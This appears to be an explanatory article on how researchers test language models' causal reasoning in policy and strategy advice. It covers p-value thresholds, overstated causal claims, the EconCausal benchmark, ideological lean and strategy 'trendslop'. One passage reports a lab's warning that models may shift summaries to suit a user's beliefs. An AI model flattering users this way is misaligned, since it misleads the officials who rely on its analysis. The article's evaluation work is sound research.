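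A lack of effect is also hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny system in which two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, because the other does the same job. Someone who only switched them off one at a time would conclude that the system uses neither. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that A matters. Written steps can have a backup too. GPT-4 may have used its written steps for addition when they were sound, and reached the answer another way when they were not.

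### Reading the answer, trace and probe together

In the table below, a trace is right if its steps follow from the structure stated in the question. A probe is right if it finds the correct answer at the end of the prompt and has passed the controls above. A model that works out the answer as it writes may not have one at that point, so a failed probe is weak evidence against causal reasoning.

| Answer | Trace | Probe | What it suggests |
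|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The model may have derived the answer, or known it first and explained it afterwards. Editing a step can help to tell these apart. |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The model probably worked out the answer while writing. |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The answer probably did not come from the trace. |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | A guess, a shortcut or errors that cancelled out. A matched pair should expose it. |
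| Wrong | Right | Right | A slip at the last step or a problem with the answer format. Asking in another format should help. |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The written work was sound, but the model misreported its result. |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model may have had the information without using it. Only an intervention on its activity can test this. |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No sign that the model derived the answer, though the probe may have missed information stored in a more complex form. |

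## Judging a policy analysis

An official who asks a model whether to expand a job-training programme has no answer key to check the recommendation against, but outsiders can test the steps that lead to it. An analyst reads studies, decides what each one shows and whether the finding applies locally, and then makes a recommendation. Researchers have written questions with known answers for most of these steps.

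### Statistical significance as a yes/no cue

Many studies report a *p-value*, the probability, if the treatment had no effect, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when this value is below 0.05. The evidence is almost equally strong at 0.049 and 0.051, so a model that answers differently for the two is reacting to the convention.

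McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tried this on 12 models in 2024 and then on OpenAI's o3-mini. They described a trial in which 52% of patients recovered with drug A and 44% with drug B. They asked the models whether another patient from the same population would be more likely to recover with A and, in a separate question, which drug to recommend to doctors. The models were to assume that there were no earlier studies. Under that assumption, the probability that A is the better drug is about 1 − p/2, which is 97.55% when p is 0.049 and 97.45% when it is 0.051.

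| Times out of 100 that the model chose drug A | Prediction, p = 0.049 | Prediction, p = 0.051 | Recommendation, p = 0.049 | Recommendation, p = 0.051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 31 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 100 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 18 |

On the prediction question, when models did not choose A, they usually answered "it cannot be determined". A strict reader could defend that answer, but the same defence would apply at p = 0.049, where these models chose A every time. The recommendation question allows no such defence. When p was 0.099, Claude 3.5 Sonnet advised all 100 times that there was no difference between the drugs, although the probability that A was better was still about 95%, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku recommended A every time at all the values near the two thresholds.

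The American Statistical Association warns that decisions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, but adding this warning to the prompt often made the models' answers worse. When the p-value was 0.051, GPT-4o mini predicted a better recovery with A in 99 of 100 trials without the warning and in 13 with it. McShane and colleagues suggest that the warning drew more attention to the p-value.

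Academic researchers made the same mistake in earlier studies with these questions, and models learn from what researchers write. All the models in the experiment are now obsolete, but models still misread p-values. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes an agent (a model that runs its own analyses) that seemed to take high p-values as signs of strong evidence. In one analysis, it compared tooth loss in humans with tooth loss in three other groups of primates. None of the three differences was significant at the 0.05 level, and one was in the opposite direction, yet the agent concluded that humans tended to have more tooth loss.

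### From a correlation to a causal claim

The analyst next decides whether a study shows a cause or only an association. A cross-sectional study, which measures people once and assigns nobody to a treatment, can generally show only an association. *Narrative License*, a web page from the University of Pennsylvania's Computational Social Science Lab, gives an example of confusing the two. The cautious version of the finding is that, among 80 undergraduates, those who used social media more had slightly higher anxiety scores, while the overstated version is that social media causes anxiety and explains the rise in mental illness among the young.

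Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the university's Annenberg School looked for such overstatement in 194,631 cross-sectional social science articles and found causal language in the title or abstract of 46% of them. The yearly share rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). A model that repeats the wording of an abstract will therefore often repeat an unsupported claim.

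The researchers also asked American graduates and GPT-4.1 to summarise 28 abstracts, each in one of four versions. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports the share of summaries that made a causal claim:

| Version of the abstract | Graduates | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Rewritten to report only associations | 49.6% | 89.8% |
| Original, with a note that the study cannot establish causality by itself | 64.2% | 41.7% |
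| The same note, with comments on the specific problems | 59.4% | 30.3% |

The verb in an abstract is a surface feature, because it cannot change what the study's design allows anyone to conclude. Rewording lowered the graduates' figure by 22 points but GPT-4.1's by only about 10, so the model still made causal claims about most abstracts that contained none. The model responded much more strongly to the note, but the note revealed the conclusion a careful reader should draw from the design, much as the easiest questions in CausalPitfalls name the confounder.

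In a second experiment, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each summarised 100 articles without that help. Silicon Canals reports that giving them the full text, which normally describes the methods, made no detectable difference compared with giving them only the abstract. Busy officials are likely to ask for plain language or practical significance, but these requests made unhedged causal claims more common in the summaries than in the abstracts. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* raises the same concern.

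When prompted to be cautious, the models reduced causal claims to an average of 5.0%. They can evidently withhold such claims, but the experiment cannot show whether they do so only when they should, because all the articles were cross-sectional and a model that hedged everything would have scored perfectly. A tester should add randomised trials with similar findings, for which "causes" is the right word, and check that the model still uses it.

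The lab also warns on its web page that models can change a summary to suit the user's beliefs. A tester can check for this by submitting the same study twice, once as a user who favours the policy and once as a user who opposes it.

Mistakes at this step have had consequences in medicine. Silicon Canals cites the Nurses' Health Study, in which women who took oestrogen after the menopause had less cardiovascular disease. Randomised trials later showed the opposite, except in younger women, who did benefit.

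### Applying a finding somewhere else

A finding can hold where researchers studied it but not where an official wants to apply it. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) is a large test of whether models account for this. The team started with working papers later published in eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini listed each paper's causal findings three times, and the team kept those that appeared in at least two of the lists. Three other models then scored the findings for accuracy and relevance, which eliminated 27.3% of them.

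This left 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers. Each consists of a treatment, an outcome, a short description of the setting, and one of four results: a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect, or mixed effects. The benchmark has three tasks:

- *One study (1,807 questions).* The model reads the setting, treatment and outcome, and predicts the result.
- *Two studies (415 questions).* The model also sees the result of a comparable study from another setting.
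- *Two studies, one with a false result (1,245 questions).* The researchers replace the earlier study's result with a wrong one and don't tell the model.

In the paper's example of a two-study question, a field experiment in Jiangxi, China, found that a higher subsidy led more people to take out insurance. The model has to predict whether a higher subsidy would also increase take-up in CommCare, a subsidised insurance exchange in Massachusetts.

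An analyst would start with the mechanism. A subsidy makes insurance cheaper, so more people buy it. The analyst would then check whether anything in Massachusetts could stop this. If the people concerned already paid nothing, a larger subsidy could not lower their price. If nearly all of them already had insurance, few would be left to sign up. Unless the description mentions something like this, the best prediction is that more people will buy insurance.

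Someone who copied the result from Jiangxi would make the same prediction. The two studies in each pair had the same result in 291 of the 415 pairs, so copying gives the right answer 70.12% of the time without any thought about the setting. Only the other 124 pairs, where the results differed, can distinguish an analyst who reasons about the setting from someone who copies.

### What the earlier finding did to the answers

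Lee and colleagues tested 19 models, 12 closed and 7 open. To find out how the earlier study affected their answers, they also asked the same questions without it, and with an unrelated study in its place. These are the average scores, with copying for comparison:

| What the model saw | Same result in both studies | Different results | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the setting in question | 83.32% | 55.81% | 75.10% |
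| That setting and an unrelated study | 79.42% | 51.83% | 71.18% |
| That setting and the comparable study | 87.74% | 44.27% | 74.75% |
| (Copying the earlier result) | 100% | 0% | 70.12% |

When the two studies had different results, seeing the earlier one lowered the models' accuracy by 11.54 points. An unrelated study lowered it by only about 4 points, so the longer prompt explains only part of the loss. The models were copying the earlier result, which they gave in 44.06% of these pairs, almost 16 points more often than when they hadn't seen it.

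Leaning towards the earlier result is sensible because it is right 70% of the time. But with the comparable study, each model averaged about 13 more right answers where the results agreed and 14 fewer where they differed, so the models gained nothing overall. A reader who used the description of the second setting well would have kept most of the gain and avoided much of the loss.

Only 50 of the 124 pairs with different results contradict each other directly, with one study finding an increase and the other a decrease. In these, the earlier study lowered accuracy by 17.26 points, more than in the other pairs. In the rest, at least one study found no significant effect or mixed effects. Two studies can also disagree because they measured slightly different things, used different methods or had chance differences in their samples. When Lee and colleagues tried stricter rules for which studies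 count as comparable, accuracy on the pairs that disagreed stayed low, but the strictest rule left only 17 pairs in total.

On the pairs with different results, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80.6% right, Claude Opus 4.6 66.1%, GPT-5.2 47.6% and the small open model Qwen3 8B 13.7%. All of these models now have successors.

### False findings and convincing explanations

In the third task, the average score fell to 58.66%. Each pair appeared three times, with only the false result changing each time. Models changed their prediction at least once in 48.82% of cases.

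One example in the paper concerns government spending in the United States. The earlier study found that more spending increased output, but the researchers told GPT-5.2 that it had found a decrease. GPT-5.2 still predicted an increase for the second study. It also attributed the supposed decrease to a regime in which monetary policy offset the spending. An official reading this would have seen a plausible economic explanation for a decrease that the earlier study had not found.

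More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. Lee and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 models and turned on extended thinking in Claude Haiku, using 100 questions per task. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.7 points when the models were given false results, and barely changed in the ordinary two-study task. The extra reasoning may have produced justifications for the false results.

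Three economists, two of them authors of the paper, answered ten questions per task:

| | Economists | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One study, economics | 35.6% | 55.8% | 47.9% |
| One study, finance | 70.0% | 91.7% | 85.5% |
| Two studies, all pairs | 70.0% | 68.9% | 61.0% |
| Two studies, different results | 47.2% | 36.3% | 22.6% |
| Two studies, one with a false result | 23.3% | 50.3% | 39.0% |

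The economists clearly outperformed the closed models only on pairs with different results, where an analyst has to recognise that a finding does not carry over. This suggests that the economists are better at recognising such cases, but there are too few questions to establish it. The models did badly in the last row, but so did the economists, who scored 23.3%. People tend to believe a published finding when they have no reason to doubt it, and the task penalises them for that.

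### Missing the null results

Models were worst at predicting when a study would find no significant effect. Averaged across the tasks, they correctly predicted only 19.16% of these results, compared with 77.58% of increases and 64.02% of decreases. An adviser with this bias would predict an effect from nearly every policy and rarely warn that one might waste money.

Part of the low score comes from how the benchmark defines its answers. "No effect" here means "no statistically significant effect", so EconCausal relies on the threshold that McShane and colleagues criticise. Suppose a subsidy raises take-up slightly. A study of 50,000 people may find a significant increase where a study of 500 does not. A model that predicts an increase for both is right about the subsidy but loses a point on the smaller study.

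Null results are also uncommon in these journals, so predicting one is usually wrong. Increases are the most common result. The small model Llama 3.2 1B got 57% of the one-study economics questions right, and its other scores are consistent with answering "increase" almost every time. The average for all 19 models on those questions was 69%, only 12 points higher. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies got 47%, so the wording of the questions does not explain the models' average.

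### Reasoning about the setting, or remembering the paper

All 2,595 papers are by well-known researchers or in well-known journals, and many were probably in the models' training data. A model that remembers a paper can give its result without thinking about the setting at all. Lee and colleagues tested for this by giving the models 68 one-study questions and asking them to name the paper. The middle column below shows how often they got the title, an author and the journal right:

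| | Identified the paper | Two studies, different results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.9% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 39.5% |

The five models that most often identified the papers also did best when the results differed. None of the other 14 scored above 48% in those cases. This pattern would be expected if the best models already knew the results, but also if stronger models both remember more and reason better.

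Lee and colleagues found no link, within any model, between being able to name a paper and answering accurately about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, was no more accurate on papers it could name than on those it could not. But with only 68 questions, the study could easily have missed a modest link. A model may also remember a study's finding, such as that minimum wages had no effect on employment in New Jersey, without remembering who wrote the study.

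Newer papers are a better control for recall. The researchers assembled 101 pairs in which the second study came out after August 2025. On these pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 90.6% to 82.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76.4% to 55.5%, but Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 79.3% to 84.2%. Average accuracy across all 19 models fell by 2.6 points, so recall cannot explain most of the overall score. It may still explain the high scores on pairs with different results. The comparison covers only overall accuracy, and a model can get much of that by copying the first study's result.

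Most of the models' correct predictions came from knowing what such policies usually do rather than from recalling particular papers. Without a description of the setting, the models still predicted 67.96% of 273 results correctly, and adding the description raised this to 73.61%. The extra 5.65 points depend on reading about the setting, which is what an official asking about a particular town needs most.

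### Questions on which political camps disagree

If a model relies on what policies usually do, its answer depends on what it believes they usually do. In a follow-up, *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) looked for findings on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would predict different results. On a minimum-wage increase, for example, free-market supporters would expect less hiring, while interventionists would expect employment to hold up. Four language models judged what each camp would expect, without seeing the actual result. The camps' predictions differed for 1,056 of the 10,490 findings. The actual result matched the interventionist prediction in 507 of these, the market prediction in 371, and neither in the rest.

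The researchers then had 20 models predict the results:

| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Findings on which the camps agree | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| Findings on which they disagree | 60.8% | 51.7% |
| Lead on findings that favour intervention over those that favour markets | 8.5 points | 14.2 points |

Seventeen of the 20 models did better when the study favoured intervention. The average lead was 20.2 points in healthcare and 1.0 point in trade. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lead of 3.3 points in the other direction. Matching the two groups of findings by topic and difficulty reduced the average lead across all models only from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

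Lee and colleagues interpret the gap in accuracy as ideological bias, but such a gap can arise without any political preference. The studies in these journals supported the interventionist prediction more often, by 57.7% to 42.3%. A forecaster who favours the more common answer when unsure will do better on findings that fit it. The models' predictions leaned towards intervention by 59.5% to 40.5%, only slightly more than the studies did.

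The direction of the mistakes is a better measure of political lean, because a forecaster whose predictions leaned exactly as far as the evidence would make equal numbers of mistakes in each direction. For closed models, mistakes towards intervention outnumbered those towards markets by only about 2 in every 100 mistakes, compared with 7 for open models and 17 for Qwen3 8B. This is fair evidence of a political lean in some open models, but little evidence of one in the closed models as a group. An official should still expect less accurate advice on contested questions, whatever the direction of the mistakes.

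### What success at forecasting adds

Forecasting contests provide evidence in the models' favour that recall of published results cannot explain, because the forecasts are made before the events happen. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The high p-value alone would not show that the teams were equally good, since a small or noisy sample can also produce one, but the lead itself was tiny. Four of the professionals still beat every AI system.

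The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result on another test. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Models that match them must be able to weigh scattered evidence about situations no study has covered, which is much of a policy analyst's work.

However, most forecasting questions are about what will happen, while a policy analyst has to say what a decision would change. In the job-training table, 38% of participants and 52% of non-participants found work. If the agency chooses participants the same way next year, a forecast of the same percentages will probably be about right, whether the programme raises employment by 10 points or lowers it by 14. Even a perfect forecasting record on such questions would therefore not help the official decide whether to expand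 the programme.

Asking models to predict the results of randomised trials before they are published would combine the strengths of both kinds of test, because the answers would be about effects and no model could have read them. EconCausal's 101 newer pairs come fairly close to this, although not all of its studies are randomised and some models may have seen early versions of the papers. The average score on these pairs was 72.17%, high enough for a model's prediction to be useful before a trial but not to replace the trial.

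### Whether experts find the analysis useful

Officials usually receive policy analysis as a briefing note, a short document that sets out a problem and recommends a response. *The End of the Policy Analyst?* (Safaei and Longo, 2024) reports an experiment comparing notes written by a language model, notes written by people, and notes written by a model and then edited by people. Two panels of retired senior public servants rated them, and only one panel knew that a machine had written some of the text. The panels judged the model's unedited notes not useful, though they might supplement an analyst's work.

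That verdict is now mainly of historical interest, because models write far better than they did then. Better writing also makes such ratings harder to interpret. A panel can judge whether a note is clear, relevant and persuasive, but it cannot tell from the note alone whether its description of a cited study's findings is accurate.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the research organisation RAND, tested that narrower skill. Systems compared claims with the policy reports they came from and sorted each claim into one of six categories, which separate, for example, a partly inaccurate claim from an unsupported one. They got 48% to 54% right, while random guessing would average about 17%. The systems therefore had some ability, but they misjudged about half the claims, which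 is too many for a reliable safeguard. The researchers call these results preliminary and suggest trying newer reasoning models.

Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis*, reached a related conclusion from two cases in their own work, one on coding material such as interviews and the other on summarising policies. Outputs that seemed plausible or scored well could still depart from the reasoning the task required, and the human evaluators did not always agree. Two cases cannot show how often this happens, but they support checking the steps behind a briefing note separately from its overall quality.

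### A recommendation without its local condition

Lee and colleagues had another model, GPT-6 Luna, classify the explanations that five models gave for their wrong predictions. In the two-study task, the most common fault, found in 26.1% of the wrong answers, was applying the earlier finding to the new setting without qualification. This fault is hard to spot in a recommendation, as an invented example shows.

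Suppose a sound study showed that a city's training programme raised employment among jobseekers from 40% to 50%. A second town has 1,000 jobseekers, 40% of whom normally find work. A model recommends the programme for all of them, on the grounds that it raised employment by 10 points in a similar place. The arithmetic is correct, and the mechanism is plausible, because training makes people more attractive to employers.

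The recommendation leaves out the number of vacancies. In the city, employers had more jobs than suitable applicants, so newly trained people filled posts that would otherwise have stayed empty. In the second town, employers have exactly 400 vacancies and fill all of them every year. Training changes who gets the jobs but not how many there are:

| | Trained people who find work | Untrained people who find work | Total |
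|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains | – | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 |
| Half train | 225 of 500 (45%) | 175 of 500 (35%) | 400 |
| Everybody trains | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | – | 400 |

The average treatment effect is zero, because 400 people find work whether everybody trains or nobody does. A local pilot that assigned training by lottery would not reveal this if it compared only its own participants with one another. With half the jobseekers in training, the trained do 10 points better than the untrained, as in the city, but they do so by taking jobs the others would have had, which economists call displacement. The town might still want the programme, for example to give the long-term unemployed a fairer share of the jobs, but it should not expect more people in work.

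A tester can turn the example into a matched pair. Both versions include the city study and the same facts about the town, except that employers struggle to fill their vacancies in one, while in the other they have a fixed number of jobs and fill them all. The model should forecast a rise in total employment in the first version and no change in the second. A model that recommends expansion in both, for the same reason, has applied the city's finding without accounting for the condition it depends on.

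A harder test, and one closer to real work, is to leave the vacancies out of the description and ask what else the model needs to know before it recommends anything. A good analyst would ask how many jobs there are. Older models rarely identified missing information of this kind. When Lee and colleagues removed the settings from their one-study questions and offered "unknown" as an answer, GPT-4o chose it for only 6.8% of the economics questions and 9.4% of the finance questions.

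## Judging strategy and organisational advice

Suppose the owner of a small furniture factory asks a model how to respond to cheaper imports. The model advises the firm to build on what makes it distinctive, stay close to its customers and invest for the long term. None of this is wrong, and a consultant might have written it, but it would suit a bank or a hospital just as well. The owner still doesn't know whether to spend this year's budget on a faster saw or on a furniture designer. That depends on facts about this factory, such as how much more its customers would pay for a better chair.

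Useful advice on such a decision makes the causal claim that this organisation, with its own money, staff and customers, would do better with one option than with the other. The polish of a strategy memo is a surface feature, because a memo can be polished whichever option is better. The causal claim is harder to check than the predictions in EconCausal, where a published study supplied the result. A company sees what happened after the option it chose but rarely finds out what would have happened under the other.

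### Seven either/or choices

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, an article in *Harvard Business Review*, tested whether models' advice depends on the company. They asked models to choose between two options in seven common dilemmas:

- look for new markets, or get more out of the existing business
- centralise decisions, or leave them to local units
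- favour short-term or long-term results
- compete with rivals, or collaborate with them
- innovate radically or incrementally
- sell something distinctive at a higher price, or a standard product at low cost
- use technology to replace workers, or to help them

They put these questions to seven models, including Claude, Gemini and Grok, and ran each one 50 times. In most of the dilemmas, nearly all the models leaned the same way, overwhelmingly choosing distinctive products over low costs, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. The models were divided only on the choice between new markets and the existing business, with ChatGPT heavily favouring new markets.

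The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on ChatGPT-5 with different prompts. They reversed the options, told the model it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, or promised a reward for success. In more than 15,000 further trials, they varied the type of company, from a technology start-up to a traditional construction firm, and the length of its description, from a few words to a detailed account.

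| What changed | Effect on the share of favoured answers |
|---|---|
| Prompt, for distinctive products and helping workers | Fell by less than 2% |
| Prompt, for the other five dilemmas | Generally moved by 22%, up or down |
| Order of the options | Fell by 19% when reversed |
| Description of the company | Moved by 11% on average, up or down |

Most of the 22% came from the order of the options. Detailed descriptions of the company weakened the model's preferences but didn't change their direction.

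### Preferences and mistakes

Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split between the options as neutral and a consistent lean as bias. But none of the questions had an established right answer, so a stable preference is not in itself an error. A competent adviser asked the same question 50 times should give the same answer each time, and an even split would look like random choice.

The wording of the options may explain some of the preferences. The article describes a company as either investing in something unique that earns a higher price or accepting "price-taker status" with a standard product. Few managers would choose to have no control over their prices. The article cites Walmart and Costco as proof that a low-cost strategy can succeed, but neither is an obvious example of a price-taker.

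The trials with different companies would be stronger evidence if the researchers had established which option suited each one. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the researchers expected answers to vary if the models were following the details of each situation. That expectation is reasonable only if the details favour different options. A start-up and a construction firm may both do better with a distinctive product, and knowing that an organisation is in healthcare does not settle whether it should centralise its purchasing. The answers moved by an average of 11%, sometimes up and sometimes down, which doesn't show whether they moved towards the better option.

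The order effect is the clearest sign of a surface cue, because no fact about a company depends on which option comes first. It also means that a test using only one order mixes the model's preference with the effect of position. Suppose a model chooses the long-term option 90% of the time when it comes first and 71% when it comes second. The 19-point gap is due to position, and the average of about 80% is a fairer measure of how much the model prefers the long term.

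Romasanta and colleagues attribute the preferences to training text, in which "differentiation" and "collaboration" have pleasant associations and "commoditization" sounds outdated. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often each idea appears in that text. Later training, in which people rate a model's answers, could also produce the same preferences.

When the researchers didn't require ChatGPT to choose between the options, it often recommended doing both. They call this the "hybrid trap" and advise managers to treat it as a warning sign, because a firm that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may end up as neither. This is a good reason to be suspicious when the options compete for the same money or require different kinds of organisation. In other cases a mixture is the best answer, and the advice should then cover how to divide the budget and what to give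 up.

### Telling a cue from a reason

A tester can find out whether a model is responding to irrelevant details by varying the relevant ones in the same experiment. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) did this with 12 models and a much simpler decision, whether to buy the standard or the premium version of a product. It covered 100 products, listed the options in both orders, and added a sentence that presented the purchase as either a treat or a practical necessity.

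On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the purchase was framed as a treat. In the ten models where the researchers measured the effects of price and quality, doubling the premium version's relative price lowered its share by 15 percentage points, and doubling its relative quality raised it by 44. These models therefore responded to both the products' features and the framing. The effect of the framing was not reliably smaller in larger models or when models reasoned in writing.

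Some of the framing gave the models a legitimate reason to choose differently. If a shopper wants to replace something "without overpaying", a good adviser would take that into account. The cleanest comparison sets paying with a gift card against paying from a bank account, when the shopper keeps any unspent balance either way. The gift card still made the models 36% more likely to choose the premium version, which was the smallest effect of any framing but is hard to justify.

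### What happened when people used the advice

None of these experiments measured whether anyone was better off for following a model's advice. Two randomised experiments with GPT-4 come closer.

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports that on a creative task about launching a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality than those without AI.

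The other task was a business case that the researchers had designed to be hard for GPT-4. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with details from interviews to find the right answer. Without AI, 84.5% of them got it right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) points out that the consultants with GPT-4 still finished faster and got higher marks for the quality of their written recommendations. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they read would therefore have preferred those from the groups that were more often wrong.

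The researchers chose this case because GPT-4 was bad at it, so the drop of about 19 points shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. GPT-4 is also long obsolete, although the study only appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026). A current model might well notice the details in the interviews.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) offered a GPT-4 business assistant to a random subset of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and compared revenues and profits over five months. The published version reports no clear effect on average. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15%.

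The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but carried out different suggestions. One explanation is that the stronger entrepreneurs were better at recognising which suggestions suited their business. If so, the model listed things that businesses often do, and the owner had to work out which would help theirs. Another possibility is that the weaker businesses could only afford the cheaper suggestions, such as cutting prices, whatever their owners thought of them. The estimates for each group are less certain than the difference between them. An average near zero would still have hidden the harm to the weaker businesses.

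### Running a battery company for eight years

Allen and McDonald tested much newer models on decisions with measurable consequences in a business school simulation. The player runs a battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At first, about 80% of the revenue comes from an established type of battery and the rest from a new type. Each year, the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between the two types.

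The player does not know the causal structure in advance. Around year four, foreign competition cuts into sales of the old battery, whatever the player does. The new battery sells well only after several years of research on the features customers want, so a single experimental investment almost never pays off. Spending too much on it too early leaves the company short of cash. The best strategy is usually to do both, keeping the old battery profitable while making modest, early investments in the new one.

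The researchers ran 34 models through the simulation and disguised its names so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. They scored each run on total profit, total revenue and the new battery's revenue in the last year, which they excluded from the total. They rescaled each outcome so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1, then took the average:

score = (profit + revenue + new-battery revenue) / 3

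OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the average of 249 MBA students. More advanced models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the students. These newer models made high profits but invested too little in the new battery.

This decline depends partly on the formula's equal weights. Suppose one run has rescaled results of 0.9 for profit, 0.5 for revenue and 0.1 for the new battery, and another has 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, the second run wins by 0.60 to 0.50. If profit counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the first wins by 0.60 to 0.575. The simulation doesn't tell players which outcome to maximise, so a model that pursued profit may have understood the market and chosen a different goal. Stating the goal would help to show whether a lower score reflects different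 aims or poor foresight.

The results also show that a model's answers to abstract questions are a poor guide to its decisions in a specific case. Romasanta and colleagues found that models, including GPT-5, almost always recommend long-term thinking, and that ChatGPT favours new markets over the existing business. When GPT-5 had to divide a budget in the simulation, it put too much into the existing business, the opposite of the mistake a manager would have expected from its stated preferences.

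### Whether text can supply a new causal theory

Some scholars think that no amount of improvement will make language models good strategists. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI predicts from existing data, while people can form causal theories that the data do not yet support. They call this gap between data and belief a data–belief asymmetry, and their example is heavier-than-air flight. Before anyone had built a working aeroplane, the evidence gave little reason to expect one. People who had a theory of how flight could work still knew which experiments to try, and those experiments produced the missing data.

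McBride's *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026) attributes the supposed limit to how models generate text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, with most of the probability going to continuations that were common in training. The program that picks the token often discards the least likely ones. McBride concludes that models are excellent at summarising, applying standard frameworks and recombining familiar ideas, but cannot produce a strategy that contradicts what nearly everyone has written.

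In 2007, for example, most of the phone industry believed that a phone needed physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a stripped-down operating system, a plastic screen and, if it was expensive, a fast 3G connection. Apple's iPhone went against all five beliefs. A language model trained on the text of 2006 would have given each choice a low probability, and the combination an even lower one.

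This argument doesn't justify its move from rare text to rare ideas, because a series of ordinary steps can lead to a conclusion that nobody has written down. When a model multiplies two long numbers, every step is routine, but the product may never have appeared anywhere. McBride also considers scientific breakthroughs out of reach for current models and attributes much of their mathematical success to recombining known patterns. The theorems that models proved in 2026 contradict this for mathematics. For business strategy, McBride acknowledges that no current test can measure whether a person or a machine can produce something truly new, so the claim rests mainly on how the models work.

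*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of short essays, includes replies to Felin from other scholars. Felipe Csaszar points out that people also learn only from the past, and that an AI system can search through millions of possible strategies and have several models criticise them. He thinks AI can learn strategy if researchers find ways to measure whether a strategy was good, as wins and losses do in chess. Karim Lakhani uses the example of flight against Felin, because the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier research and failures, which made their breakthrough partly a recombination. He accepts that models lack causal reasoning but says the fair comparison is with executives, who seldom use strict causal logic either.

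In his own essay, Felin imagines a language model trained on everything written by 1633, and says it would have rejected Galileo's claim that the Earth moves round the Sun. He adds that researchers have since trained models only on text from before a cut-off date, such as 1913, and that these models reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time. But most educated people in 1633 would also have rejected Galileo's theory, and Galileo had a telescope with which to make new observations. The thought experiment therefore shows the limits of relying on existing text at least as much as the limits of language models. A model that can propose an observation and read the result is in a better position, and Felin and Holweg themselves stress the importance of experiments that create new data.

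Some recent evidence also goes against the claim that models can only analyse the past. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Csaszar and two colleagues compared forecasts by models and people for 30 technology ventures that were then raising money through crowdfunding. Nobody knew the outcomes yet, so they could not have been in any model's training data. The models did better than the people, according to the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*.

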